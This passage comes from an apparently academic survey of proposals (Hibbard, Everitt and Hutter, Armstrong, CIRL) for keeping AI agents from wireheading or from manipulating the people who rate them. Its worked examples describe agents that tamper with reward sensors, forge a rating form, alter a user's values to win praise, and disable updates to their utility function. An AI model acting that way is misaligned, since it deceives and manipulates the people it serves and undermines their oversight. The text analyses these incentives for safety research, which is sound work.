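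For this to work, the history has to include the agent's actions. If the agent has programmed the delusion box to show it good news, the history includes that action, and under an accurate model the good news is not evidence about the world. The agent also needs a training period because it starts without a model. During this period, a separate utility function motivates it to learn, and afterwards it switches to the model-based one.

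### Betting on a variable

Hibbard's second example shows the effect in numbers. The world contains a true-or-false variable s, which keeps its value for four time steps before a coin toss decides its next value. Two other variables, r and v, time the tosses. At each step r flips, and v flips if r was true the step before, so the pair cycles through four combinations. When both are false, a toss decides the next value of s.

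The agent sees s at each step unless it switches on a delusion box, which shows it whatever value it has chosen. It also bets on the value of s at the next step, and gets a utility of 1 if the bet is right and 0 if it's wrong.

During training, the agent can discover that s is distinct from what it sees. It waits for the value to change, turns the box on for a step or two so that it sees something else, and then turns the box off. The earlier value always comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it.

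An agent that keeps watching can predict the next value of s with certainty on three steps out of four, because it has seen the current value and knows when the next toss is due. On the fourth step it has to guess, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of s at the next toss. From then on it has to guess on every bet, and its average utility is 0.5.

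The result depends on comparing the bet with s in the model. If the designer had compared it with the agent's observation instead, the agent could turn on the box, show itself its last bet, and win every time.

| Utility compares the bet with | Agent keeps watching | Agent leaves the box on |
|---|---|---|
| the observation | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| s in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

In Hibbard's first example, the agent bets on a variable that it never sees directly and must infer from two others. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), its estimates are 99% correct if it watches and 50% correct if it doesn't. Even one step with the box on makes the estimates slightly worse.

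### When it pays to keep looking

Hibbard's general explanation is that the agent gets more utility when the probabilities in the formula are close to 0 or 1, and that it has to keep observing the world to get them there. This is clearly right when utility comes from betting on a variable. But in both examples the agent's actions don't affect the variable it bets on, whereas a real assistant is meant to change things.

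Hibbard mentions a more realistic goal, a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. By the formula, the agent's utility is then the probability that John is healthy. If this is 0.8, a perfect check-up would change it to 1 with probability 0.8 or to 0 with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.8, so the information is worth nothing unless the agent can act on it. Now suppose the agent has a drug that cures John half the time if he is ill and makes him ill half the time if he is well. Doing nothing yields 0.8, and giving him the drug without checking yields 0.5. Checking first and treating him only if he is ill yields 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the check-up is worth 0.1.

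The agent gains nothing from the delusion box, with or without the drug. If it programs the box to show a healthy John, the picture is explained in its model by the box, and the probability stays at 0.8. This protection doesn't require the agent to want accurate estimates, so it covers more goals than Hibbard's explanation does. It is also weaker, because an agent with no use for the information is indifferent to the box and has no reason to avoid it.

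Hibbard acknowledges a similar limit. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything, so it places no value on further observation. In 2015 he answered that the universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly. Still, the incentive to keep observing may be very small for tasks that depend only on things that are easy to predict.

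Hibbard says he argues from examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids deluding itself. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* surveys the proposals and concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving optimizers above a certain capacity. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) is more hopeful. It argues that model-based utility is a way to avoid wireheading, if the delusion box is the right way to extend that idea to agents that have no reward signal.

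### Finding John Smith in the model

The designer has to write the utility function before the model exists. This is not a problem in chess, because the designer can program in the whole model from the start. Hibbard says it is impossible to define a model-based utility function without any knowledge of the environment. In the physical world, which falls between these cases, the designer writes a specification, a description that the agent will later match to some structure in the model it has learned. The specification can consist of text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or almost anything else. For John Smith, it might include his name, address and some photographs, along with a description of what counts as being healthy.

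In the betting examples, the specification is a phrase such as "the environment variable that is observed", and the models are small enough for a person to check which part of the model the phrase matches. For the first example, Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 candidate sets of rules for the three hidden variables. Only one set fitted the observations, apart from a duplicate that listed two inputs in the opposite order. No known algorithm finds the most probable program for a realistic environment, so an agent would have to settle for a good program. Two equally good programs might divide the world into different parts.

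Hibbard assumes the agent has a matching algorithm and does not supply one. He points to research on recognizing people and objects from such descriptions. But recognizing John in a photograph is a different task from finding him among the internal states of a learned program, which may not resemble a person at all.

The agent's model may not contain a match. For example, it could predict the readings at John's clinic quite well without having any part that represents his health. Hibbard says that the agent then either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears.

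A specification may also match several things in the agent's model. "John's health" could refer to the condition of his body, the entry in his medical file, or what he says when someone asks how he is. A good model may well contain all three, because each helps predict what the agent will observe. If the specification is matched to the file, the agent can raise its utility by editing the file. Its model will represent the edited file accurately, so an incentive for accurate estimates does not prevent this.

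A match can also change later. An agent in the physical world should keep learning, and Hibbard accepts that its specifications may then bind to different structures. In 2015 he identifies a conflict here. Updating the utility function along with the model brings it closer to what the designers meant, but the agent may have a reason to remove the updates, much as the considering agent on the board avoided the user. (Hibbard's remedy is a two-stage agent, in which one program learns the model and another acts on it.)

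Hibbard answers the complaint that his design needs an accurate model by saying that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. His reply is fair, since any agent that plans needs a good model. But it doesn't address the problem of matching the specification to the model, because the specification can pick out the wrong part of a model that predicts everything correctly.

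In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) say the main drawback of such agents is that their designers must specify a utility function by hand. This is hard for a vague goal like making humans happy. The function must also take the agent's internal representation of the world as input, and the designers may not be able to read that representation if it is a neural network. Designers of a reward-seeking agent avoid both problems because a person can reward the outcomes they like.

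### Rewards that depend on history or belief

Everitt and colleagues fit Hibbard's idea into their own framework, alongside an alternative called a history-based reward function. Its input is the whole record of actions and observations, as in Dewey's observation-utility maximizers. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based function that avoids the input problem by rewarding the agent only while it follows that policy. On the board with the fake diamonds, this function would reward the agent for taking one step up, then stepping to the right, and then stopping.

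A designer who knew the right actions could program them directly, so a reward function is useful only if it rewards success however the agent achieves it. This is difficult when the agent can influence what its observations mean. History-based rewards also don't prevent the agent from tampering with the reward function, because a function that has been replaced can no longer penalize the agent.

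Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that optimal policies exist for a broad class of utility functions over histories. Some of the hypotheses that an ideal learner considers stop making predictions after a finite number of steps. Wyeth and Hutter show that the designer can treat this either as a chance that the agent dies, and assign utilities to the shortened histories, or as ignorance about what comes next.

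Everitt and colleagues' version of Hibbard's proposal is a belief-based reward function, which takes the agent's belief state as its input. The belief state summarizes the agent's history, and the agent uses it to predict what it will observe. Observations no longer affect the reward directly and serve only to keep the agent's beliefs accurate.

A belief state is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the predictive model that produced it. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent is 90% confident that it is in state 1. One predictive model might encode this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward equals the first number, switching from the first model to the second cuts the reward from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the world nor the agent's confidence has changed. The agent would now get more reward by bringing about state 2. Either tampering or ordinary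 further training could cause such a switch.

The agent's aims are then time-inconsistent, as they are when its reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues claim that a considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, for the same reason that it may preserve its reward function (claim 8). It could also let the model change and adjust the reward function to fit. They also claim that an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model (claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private.

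Everitt and colleagues say the ignoring version solves the input problem only if the reward function interprets the agent's belief states correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent may gain by getting into those states. This is the matching problem again, with a list of numbers in place of a program. They add that correct interpretation is possible in principle, because the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs is stable if the agent doesn't alter its predictive model.

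The beliefs must also contain the relevant information, so observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. On the board, the agent's view is clear at the start, and adding a fifth fake clears it again, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict future observations. Ann's values are harder to learn because the assistant can observe only her words and behaviour.

### When the state includes the sensors

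A utility function over states of the world can directly reward an agent for deluding itself, because the agent's sensors are part of the world that its model describes. Everitt and Hutter show this by splitting the state into two parts, an inner state and a function d that describes how the agent has altered its reward signal. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent gains nothing by changing d. If a change in d can shift the utility of a state by at most a small amount ε, it can shift the expected utility of an action by at most ε.

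But a designer could also write u(s) = d(u′(s)), where u′(s) is the undistorted score of state s. This is a function of the state of the world, yet it assigns the highest utility to states in which d always returns 1. An agent with this utility function would delude itself while accurately modeling its own delusion. Everitt and Hutter conclude that a state-based utility function does not necessarily prevent wireheading.

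In a footnote, they report Hibbard's private reply that his model-based utility functions are "different in spirit" from functions of the inner state. They don't explain the difference, and they add that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both kinds. Hibbard can fairly say that nobody following his proposal would deliberately write d into the utility function, but a loose specification could have the same effect by accident, as when "John's health" ends up referring to his medical file.

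Ann's assistant faces the same difficulty. Suppose its specification is "Ann is pleased with the work", and give it a third option besides working well and altering her. It can forge her form to show 1.0, while doing work that she would rate at 0.2. The specification could match any of these structures in its model:

| Structure in the model | Works well | Forges the form | Alters Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
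| the number on the form | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ann's satisfaction when she rates | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| the work judged by her earlier standards | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All of them give 0.7 for good work, so a long record of honest work would not reveal which one the assistant is using. Ann's satisfaction when she rates is the most natural match for the phrase. Using it removes the gain from forgery, but the assistant still gets 1.0 for altering Ann, and it is not deluded, because the altered Ann really is pleased. To remove that gain as well, the designer has to specify both whose standards count and from what date.

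## Scoring the future by people's values at a fixed date

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) had already proposed a way to specify both. Its agent predicts the future with a learned model and has modelled people score the predicted futures, using the values they held on the day the agent began to act. Of all the designs, this one specifies the unaltered human most directly. For Ann's assistant, that human is Ann as she was on the day the assistant began to act.

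Hibbard consults models of people because he doubts that real people can write down their values. In one experiment he cites, men chose between photographs of two women, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they preferred it. Hibbard compares specifying values to machine translation, where programs that learn from large samples of text do better than rules written by linguists. But learning human values requires a powerful AI, which isn't safe until it has learned them, so he splits the agent into two stages.

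### A first stage that only watches

The first-stage agent only learns a model. From a record h₀ of its observations, it picks the program q that maximizes P(h₀ | q) × ρ(q), the same rule as in Hibbard's earlier work. The record has to contain actions to show how people respond to an AI's actions, but Hibbard doesn't want this agent to act. In its place, he uses a large number of surrogates, separate AI agents of about human ability that talk with people and show them things. The first-stage agent watches for a period that its designers set, then reports its model.

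Hibbard proves that this agent will report the model accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions, such as seizing computers to improve its results. One can treat P(h₀ | q) × ρ(q) as the agent's utility and the report as its only action. The record h₀ is complete before the agent computes anything, so the report can't change it, and the agent can get the highest score only by finding the best program. The record might contain enough information to work out what people will do with the model, but the agent makes no predictions and so never considers the effects of its report.

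The proof is sound for the agent as defined, but it doesn't cover the surrogates, which Hibbard assumes are safe. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014, revised 2015), he defends this assumption by arguing that each surrogate talks to one person and never to another surrogate, so none of them can build a model of society and manipulate it. This is a reason to think that surrogates can't take over the world, but not that they leave people as they were. A surrogate that talks only to Ann is the kind that might make her dependent on it. If it does so during the first stage, the second stage will use the altered Ann's values.

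### Two versions of the score

The second-stage agent acts in the world. To evaluate a plan, it runs the model forward to a possible future and asks each modelled person for a number between 0 and 1. Hibbard's first version of the score for one person is u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)), where the symbols mean the following:

- d is a person, such as Ann.
- z′ is one possible sequence of the model's internal states, running up to some future time.
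- h_d(z′) is what happens to d in that sequence.
- u_d(z′) is d's values as they stand at the end of the sequence, written as a function that assigns a number to what happens.

The agent estimates this number by asking the modelled person a question at the end of z′, through the same channel that the surrogates used with the real person. The model is probabilistic, so the modelled person might give different answers. The agent averages the answers, weighted by their probabilities, and excludes cases where no answer comes within a time limit.

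Hibbard points out the flaw in this version, which is that z′ appears in both places, so the agent can raise the score by improving what happens to people or by changing the values with which they judge it. If the assistant works well, the modelled future Ann gives 0.7, but if it alters her, the model is of the altered Ann, who gives 1.0. The assistant therefore alters the real Ann, although it never reads a rating from her.

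His repair replaces u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) with u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′)). Here z₀ is a sequence of internal states that stops at the end of the record h₀, when the second stage begins. The formula now gives the score that Ann, with her values at that date, assigns to what happens to her later. Working well still gets 0.7. Altering her gets 0.2, because the modelled Ann of the earlier date dislikes a future in which she depends on her assistant. Nothing the assistant does later can change z₀, so it can no longer raise its score by modifying her values. If the record fits several versions of the earlier Ann, the assistant averages over them, weighted by their probabilities.

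The repaired score is harder to compute because the earlier Ann has not lived through the future she is judging. Hibbard therefore runs two copies of the model, one stopped at z₀ and the other at z′, and connects them. The modelled Ann in the first copy explores an interactive picture of the world in the second, covering a short interval at the end of z′, and then gives her score.

This handles some cases better than a stored reward function fitted to Ann's ratings of building work. When the assistant could improve her house by making her obsessed with it, such a function included the better house but not her lost savings. The modelled Ann can see the house, the empty bank account and how she has changed, and give the whole future a lower score. But a modelled person may also approve of being changed. Derek, who wants to be a poet even if it makes him miserable, could see his miserable future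 and still give it a high score. The repaired score has the same form as the initial reward objective that Carroll and colleagues criticize, so their objection applies to it too.

### Fixing the list of people

The agent averages the scores of everyone in D₀, the set of people alive when the second stage begins. Before averaging, it applies to each score a function that rises steeply at low scores and flattens out at high ones, so raising a score of 0.1 increases the average more than raising a score of 0.7 by the same amount.

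D₀ has to be fixed for the same reason as the values. Suppose Ann is the only person and scores her life at 0.7, and the agent can create nine people who are delighted by everything. Counting them would raise the plain average to (0.7 + 9 × 1.0)/10 = 0.97 without benefiting Ann. With D₀ fixed, new people affect the score only to the extent that the people on the list care about them.

Hibbard has the designers compile D₀ as an explicit list of people, so the agent never has to decide who counts as a person and can't gain by stretching the definition. But the designers then make that decision for everyone, and the values of anyone born after the date aren't counted. Hibbard says the key point about such a system is whether its utility function is democratic or serves just a few people, which depends partly on who writes the list.

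### What the modelled people have to get right

A list of names is useful only if each name is attached to the right part of the learned model. Hibbard's earlier design left this matching problem open, and the two-stage agent reduces it. Nobody has to find Ann's values among the model's internal states, because the agent can question the model in ordinary language and read the answers. Hibbard stresses that designers need not understand how the model produces human behaviour. But the agent still has to identify what happens to Ann in each future, and the answers it reads have to be hers. If her husband usually answered the surrogate's messages, the model may have learned to predict his replies under her name.

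The modelled Ann must also answer as the real Ann would. The first stage rewards a program for predicting the record, which consists of ordinary conversations and daily life. The record contains no case of Ann exploring a simulated future and scoring it, so the model's answer is an extrapolation. Two programs could predict her conversations equally well and give different scores to the same future. Nobody can check most of the scores, because the agent considers far more futures than a person could judge. Hibbard replies that long-married couples can finish each other's sentences, and that a more capable AI could come to know people at least that well. This comparison supports predictions about familiar matters more than predictions about futures unlike anything in the record.

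Even a perfect copy of Ann might misjudge a future after a short visit. The tour software is part of the agent's definition, so the agent doesn't choose a flattering route for her, but it does choose which futures to bring about. Suppose she would give 0.7 to proper repairs to her house, and 0.9 to a cheap job that hides the damp behind fresh plaster, because she doesn't find the damp on the tour. The agent then does the cheap job. Seeing a future may also influence how Ann scores it. If the altered Ann looks radiant enough, the earlier Ann may give that future more than 0.2. The fixed date rules out any gain from changing the judge's values in the real world, but the agent can still gain from futures that mislead or win over the judge in the simulation.

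Hibbard himself raises part of this objection when he says that the modelled person is "visualizing rather than experiencing first person". He also concedes that human values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function, and that he can't prove the second stage avoids all unintended behaviour. But he argues that it won't cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction nearly the lowest score. This argument is strongest for outcomes that are obvious to any visitor. In the book he adds that the alternative would be to extract people's values from the model without questioning anyone, which nobody knows how to do.

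### Whether to move the date

The agent should keep learning, so it should periodically replace h₀ with its latest record and fit a new model. In 2012, Hibbard leaves open whether it should then also update the list of people and relearn their values. He writes that it should, to keep up with changing people and new births, but that letting the utility function evolve could be risky.

A person choosing alone faces the same puzzle. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a philosophical blog post, asks which values should guide someone deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate, when their values will change over time. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, describes two ways an AI system may go wrong, by changing people's values illegitimately or by preventing legitimate changes.

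By the time of the book, Hibbard has decided against a permanent date. He says the agent "must periodically redefine its utility function", and asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. But moving the date creates an incentive that a permanent date doesn't. Suppose that Ann, left to herself, will come to prefer plain rooms to ornate ones. Her present values score an ornate house at 0.7 and a plain one at 0.4. If the assistant will relearn her values next year, it can predict that it will then remove the ornaments, a loss of 0.3 by the values it uses now. It can prevent the loss by disabling the update, or by keeping Ann away from whatever would change her taste. With a permanent date, it would have no need to do either, because it would keep serving her old taste even after she changed.

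In 2012 Hibbard suggested building the updates into the agent's definition, so that the agent never evaluates whether to make them. The book acknowledges that the agent may still gain by removing the updates, and cites Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). That paper points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it learns, and those values can give it a reason to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong reports that the problem can be fully solved for agents that hold probabilities over several utility functions.

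Updating the list also causes problems. Hibbard suggests that the current members decide by consensus who joins. Removing the dead is more dangerous, because an agent could then raise the average score by letting low scorers die. If two people score 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, and the second person's death would raise it to 0.8. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead on the list with a score of 0, so that the death would instead lower the average to 0.4.

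### A filter for changed values

The book mainly adds a utility function that takes three histories: one from which the agent learns its model, one that sets the date at which people's values are taken, and one to be scored. The agent can then improve its model without changing that date. Hibbard combines this function with an agent from *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014), which computes how much value followed each of its past actions and learns to predict the value of its next action.

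Hibbard considers two ways to set the date. If the agent scores each action by people's values just before it, the agent learns to serve people as they change, but it also has an incentive to change them. If the agent scores all its actions by people's values at one date, and its definition periodically moves that date forward, it has an incentive to stop the date from moving. Hibbard chooses the first option and adds a filter. For each past action, the agent scores the events that followed twice, once by people's values just before the action and once by their values at a later time. If the later values give a higher score, the filter treats the action as having modified people and sets the action's value to 0.

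Hibbard offers three versions of the filter. The strictest rejects an action if the score is higher at any later time, another looks at the average change, and a third looks at the trend. For Ann, if her new standards last, all three give the results in the last column:

| | Values in the future (first version) | Values at the date (repair) | Values before the action, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
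| Works well | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Works well and truthfully explains a difficulty | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Alters Ann | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The filter stops the assistant from altering Ann, but it penalizes an honest explanation equally, since both make her score the same work more highly. With the permanent date, the assistant merely gained nothing by explaining. The filter also allows any change that makes people harder to please. And it compares Ann before and after an action, which doesn't show that the action caused the change. If she mellows with age, harmless actions from before she mellowed will fail the test.

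Carroll and colleagues instead compare how a person's states of mind develop with how they would have developed had the AI done nothing, and they count any difference as the AI's influence. One of the eight objectives they examine scores each moment by the values the person would have had by then without the AI. It would take account of Ann's mellowing but not of the assistant's effect on her. But this objective gives the assistant no credit for helping her to better values than she would have reached alone, and it still rewards the AI for pushing Derek into poetry, because without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing only policies that are no worse than inaction when judged by any of the person's possible values. In the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, that rule allows only inaction.

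Hibbard warns that his whole proposal is complex and therefore likely to contain errors. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019), he later compared it with a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He describes the modelled values there as "not static", because the agent relearns them periodically, and agrees with Russell that nobody should use AI to engineer people's preferences. He also calls it an interesting question how people today would value futures in which their values have changed. For some people, the answer might make it unnecessary to move the date. If the present Ann wants her later wishes respected, she will give a high score to a future in which she likes plain rooms and has them. If she thinks her present taste is correct, she won't, and an assistant tied to today's date will keep the ornaments.

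## Treating the person's preferences as a fact the agent cannot change

Hibbard's agent takes Ann's values from a model of her at some moment, so the design must specify a date. Another group of designs avoids this by treating what Ann wants as a hidden fact that the agent cannot change, and everything she says or does as evidence about it. In these designs, that fact plays the role of the unaltered human.

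An assistant whose reward depends on a person's hidden preferences gains nothing by making that person praise its work. The praise doesn't change those preferences, just as cooling a thermometer doesn't cure a fever. But if the assistant doesn't know that something has distorted the person's feedback, it can still misjudge what the person wants.

### Learning which utility function to use

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is unsure which utility function is the right one. It has a set of candidate functions U and a rule, P(U | h), that gives the probability of each candidate after any history h of actions and observations. It picks the action with the highest value of

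Σ P(h | action) Σ P(U | h) U(h),

where the first sum runs over possible histories and the second over the candidates. The agent therefore scores each possible future by what it will then believe about its goal. This makes it willing to learn, so a sandwich drone built this way would ask where to deliver.

As *Value learners & wireheading* points out, the agent can't get more utility by physically rewriting its utility function, because it uses the rule P(U | h) in judging every plan. But people supply the evidence for that rule, and the agent can influence people.

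Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how this goes wrong with an example he calls "Cake or Death". An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives equal probability to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can ask which is correct. Suppose it already knows that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 each, and causing three deaths has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it causes the deaths without asking.

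The fault is that the agent can predict which way its values will change. A consistent reasoner can't predict which way its beliefs about facts will change, since anyone who knows what they will learn tomorrow should believe it today. Armstrong's matching requirement for values, "conservation of expected ethics", is that whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now.

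Armstrong then shows that this requirement is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of the easy option or one of the hard option, and will find out which is which before it acts. It also knows that if it asks, it will be told that the hard option is the moral one. Asking favours neither cake nor death on average, so the requirement holds. Yet the agent expects a utility of 1 if it asks and 1.5 if it doesn't. Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement so that it must also hold given any particular fact, such as that death is the easy option.

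### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes these ideas as two properties. It defines a learning process as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after a complete history.

- A process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possibilities. Otherwise it is unriggable.
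- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Otherwise it is influenceable.

An uninfluenceable process satisfies P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

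Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 to someone who values banking, while medicine is worth only 1 to someone who values medicine. The same habit of asking falls into a different class depending on what the child expects the parents to say:

| What the child expects | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
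| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | uninfluenceable | both parents reveal the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable | neither parent favours banking on average, but the choice of parent matters if they disagree |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | riggable | the child picks a career by picking a parent |

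In the riggable case, the child accepts a penalty to get the preferred answer. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though the penalty makes asking her the worse choice under both reward functions.

Influence without rigging can also do harm. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a version of the gridworld where the mother's answer counts as correct but the father stands closer. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent learned to ask the father. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer.

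### Learning from a reward signal

An assistant that takes Ann's ratings at face value can secure high ratings by altering her, if it knows that this works. Everitt and Hutter show how easily a learner ends up in this position. In their value reinforcement learning, the reward is evidence about a true utility function that the agent never observes directly. A person looks at the state of the world and gives a reward equal to that state's true utility, but the agent receives this reward through sensors that it may have altered.

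The agent uses one set of probabilities, B, to predict which rewards it will receive, and another, C, to learn from those rewards. Using B, it can correctly predict that a rigged sensor will always report 1. When it learns using C, it assumes that every reward is the true utility of the state.

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess program gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1 and 1/3 to one that scores it at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. The program can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. Under C, a reward of 1 in a lost position proves that losing is good, so the program values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that a program of this kind assigns each action the same value that a standard reinforcement learner would.

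Their remedy is to allow only actions after which B and C agree on the probability of every reward. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test, because B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 and C gives it 1/3. For the actions that pass, the value of an action a reduces to

Σ B(s | a) Σ C(u) u(s),

where s is the resulting state and u a candidate utility function. The reward has dropped out of the formula. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program plays on. In a simulation with 20 states, a standard learner always chose a state with a sensor stuck at the maximum. The constrained agent, under most settings, could choose only states with intact sensors.

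With this test, designers don't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor. But they must make B and C agree wherever the sensors are intact, and how to do this reliably is an open question. The theorem also covers only a single action and a single reward. And although the agent has no incentive to tamper, it could still delude itself by accident, or someone else could delude it.

### A game in which only the person knows the goal

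In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model the person as a player rather than a source of signals. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ. Only the human sees θ, and it never changes. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and learns from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can play optimally even if the robot considers only the current state and its current probabilities for θ.

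In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If θ is 0.49 and she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she works as if alone would conclude from two staples that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 to teach the robot.

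Two staples are evidence of different things depending on whether the person is working or teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the robot's update depends on the human's entire policy, not just on the action it observes.

In later work, preferences can vary, but the assistant still cannot change them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets them differ from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. In this game, Ann could mellow with age, but not because of anything an assistant did.

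### What Claim 4 rules out

Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. In their diagram, the reward depends on the state and on Θ∗, the intended reward function. The agent can't see Θ∗ but learns about it from D_t, the data that the user provides at time t. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to Θ∗, so the agent can't tamper with it. It can still influence the data, and here Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions:

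1. The data are private to the agent, so there is no arrow from D_t to any state.
2. The data tell the agent nothing about how the world will develop, so there is no arrow from Θ∗ to any state.
3. Rewards don't depend on the data, so there is no arrow from D_t to any reward.

Under these assumptions, a direct learning agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function (Claim 4). The first and third assumptions ensure that the data can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent can value them only as information. The second ensures that the data are informative only about Θ∗. The agent therefore has a reason to seek correction. On the board of rocks and diamonds, it goes to the user as soon as it can, if it knows it can trust the user's update.

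The claim covers what Ann tells the assistant but not Ann herself, so the assistant may still gain by changing how she spends her money. Θ∗ includes how much she values her savings and independence, but the assistant has to learn this before it can take it into account.

### From preference to praise

The agent learns about θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(data | θ).

The last factor, the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the person's preferences were θ. These designs depend on it, but as Everitt and colleagues explain, the agent can't learn it from experience, because it never observes Θ∗ and so can't check its guesses. The designers have to specify it. One common choice, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest, is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what serves their preferences and make serious mistakes less often than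 minor ones. But feedback that the agent has tampered with may not follow this pattern.

Suppose Ann's assistant gives probability 0.9 to her disliking M and 0.1 to her liking it, where both refer to her unaltered taste. M then happens, and she praises it. If the assistant knows that an altered Ann praises M whatever her original taste was, the praise has probability 1 either way, and its belief stays at

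(0.9 × 1)/(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9.

If it takes the praise as sincere, it gives praise a probability of 0.1 if she dislikes M and 0.9 if she likes it. Its belief that she dislikes M then falls to

(0.9 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The table adds an assistant that thinks M has an even chance of altering her. In the last column, she praises M a second time:

| How the assistant models Ann after M | Belief that she dislikes M, after one round of praise | After two |
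|---|---|---|
| She praises M whatever her taste | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Half the time altered, otherwise sincere | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Always sincere | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Let M be worth 0.2 if Ann dislikes it and 1.0 if she likes it, and let good work be worth 0.7. The trusting assistant values M at 0.28 at first, 0.6 after one round of praise, and 0.92 after two. From then on it prefers M to good work. The assistant that merely suspects an alteration never values M above 0.34.

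Before M, the trusting assistant expects praise with a probability of only 0.18 and criticism with a probability of 0.82. Praise would leave its belief that Ann dislikes M at 0.5, and criticism would raise it to about 0.99. On average it expects to end up at 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.99, which is about 0.9, where it started. By its own calculation its learning is uninfluenceable, so it expects to gain nothing from M as a source of praise. But M may happen by accident, or another system may alter Ann, and then she praises M every time. The proofs guarantee only that the agent doesn't expect its actions to push its beliefs in either direction, so those beliefs can still be wrong.

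The assistant may also learn from experience that M always brings praise, yet still treat the praise as sincere. Like the chess program that loses on purpose, it can then foresee its own change of belief. Everitt and Hutter's test would detect this, because praise has a probability of 1 in one set of probabilities and 0.18 in the other. But the test detects only tampering whose effects the agent can predict.

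A likelihood can be wrong in more ordinary ways. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are mistaken about which options a person had. If Ann chose grey paint only because the shop had no other colour, a robot that assumed she had other options could wrongly infer that she prefers grey. Some of these mistakes are very harmful, while others do no harm on average. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who overlooks a security vulnerability in code. A system that learns from her feedback may conclude that vulnerabilities are good. If the designers know how she misreads the code, they can sometimes use the same kind of feedback to work out what she wants.

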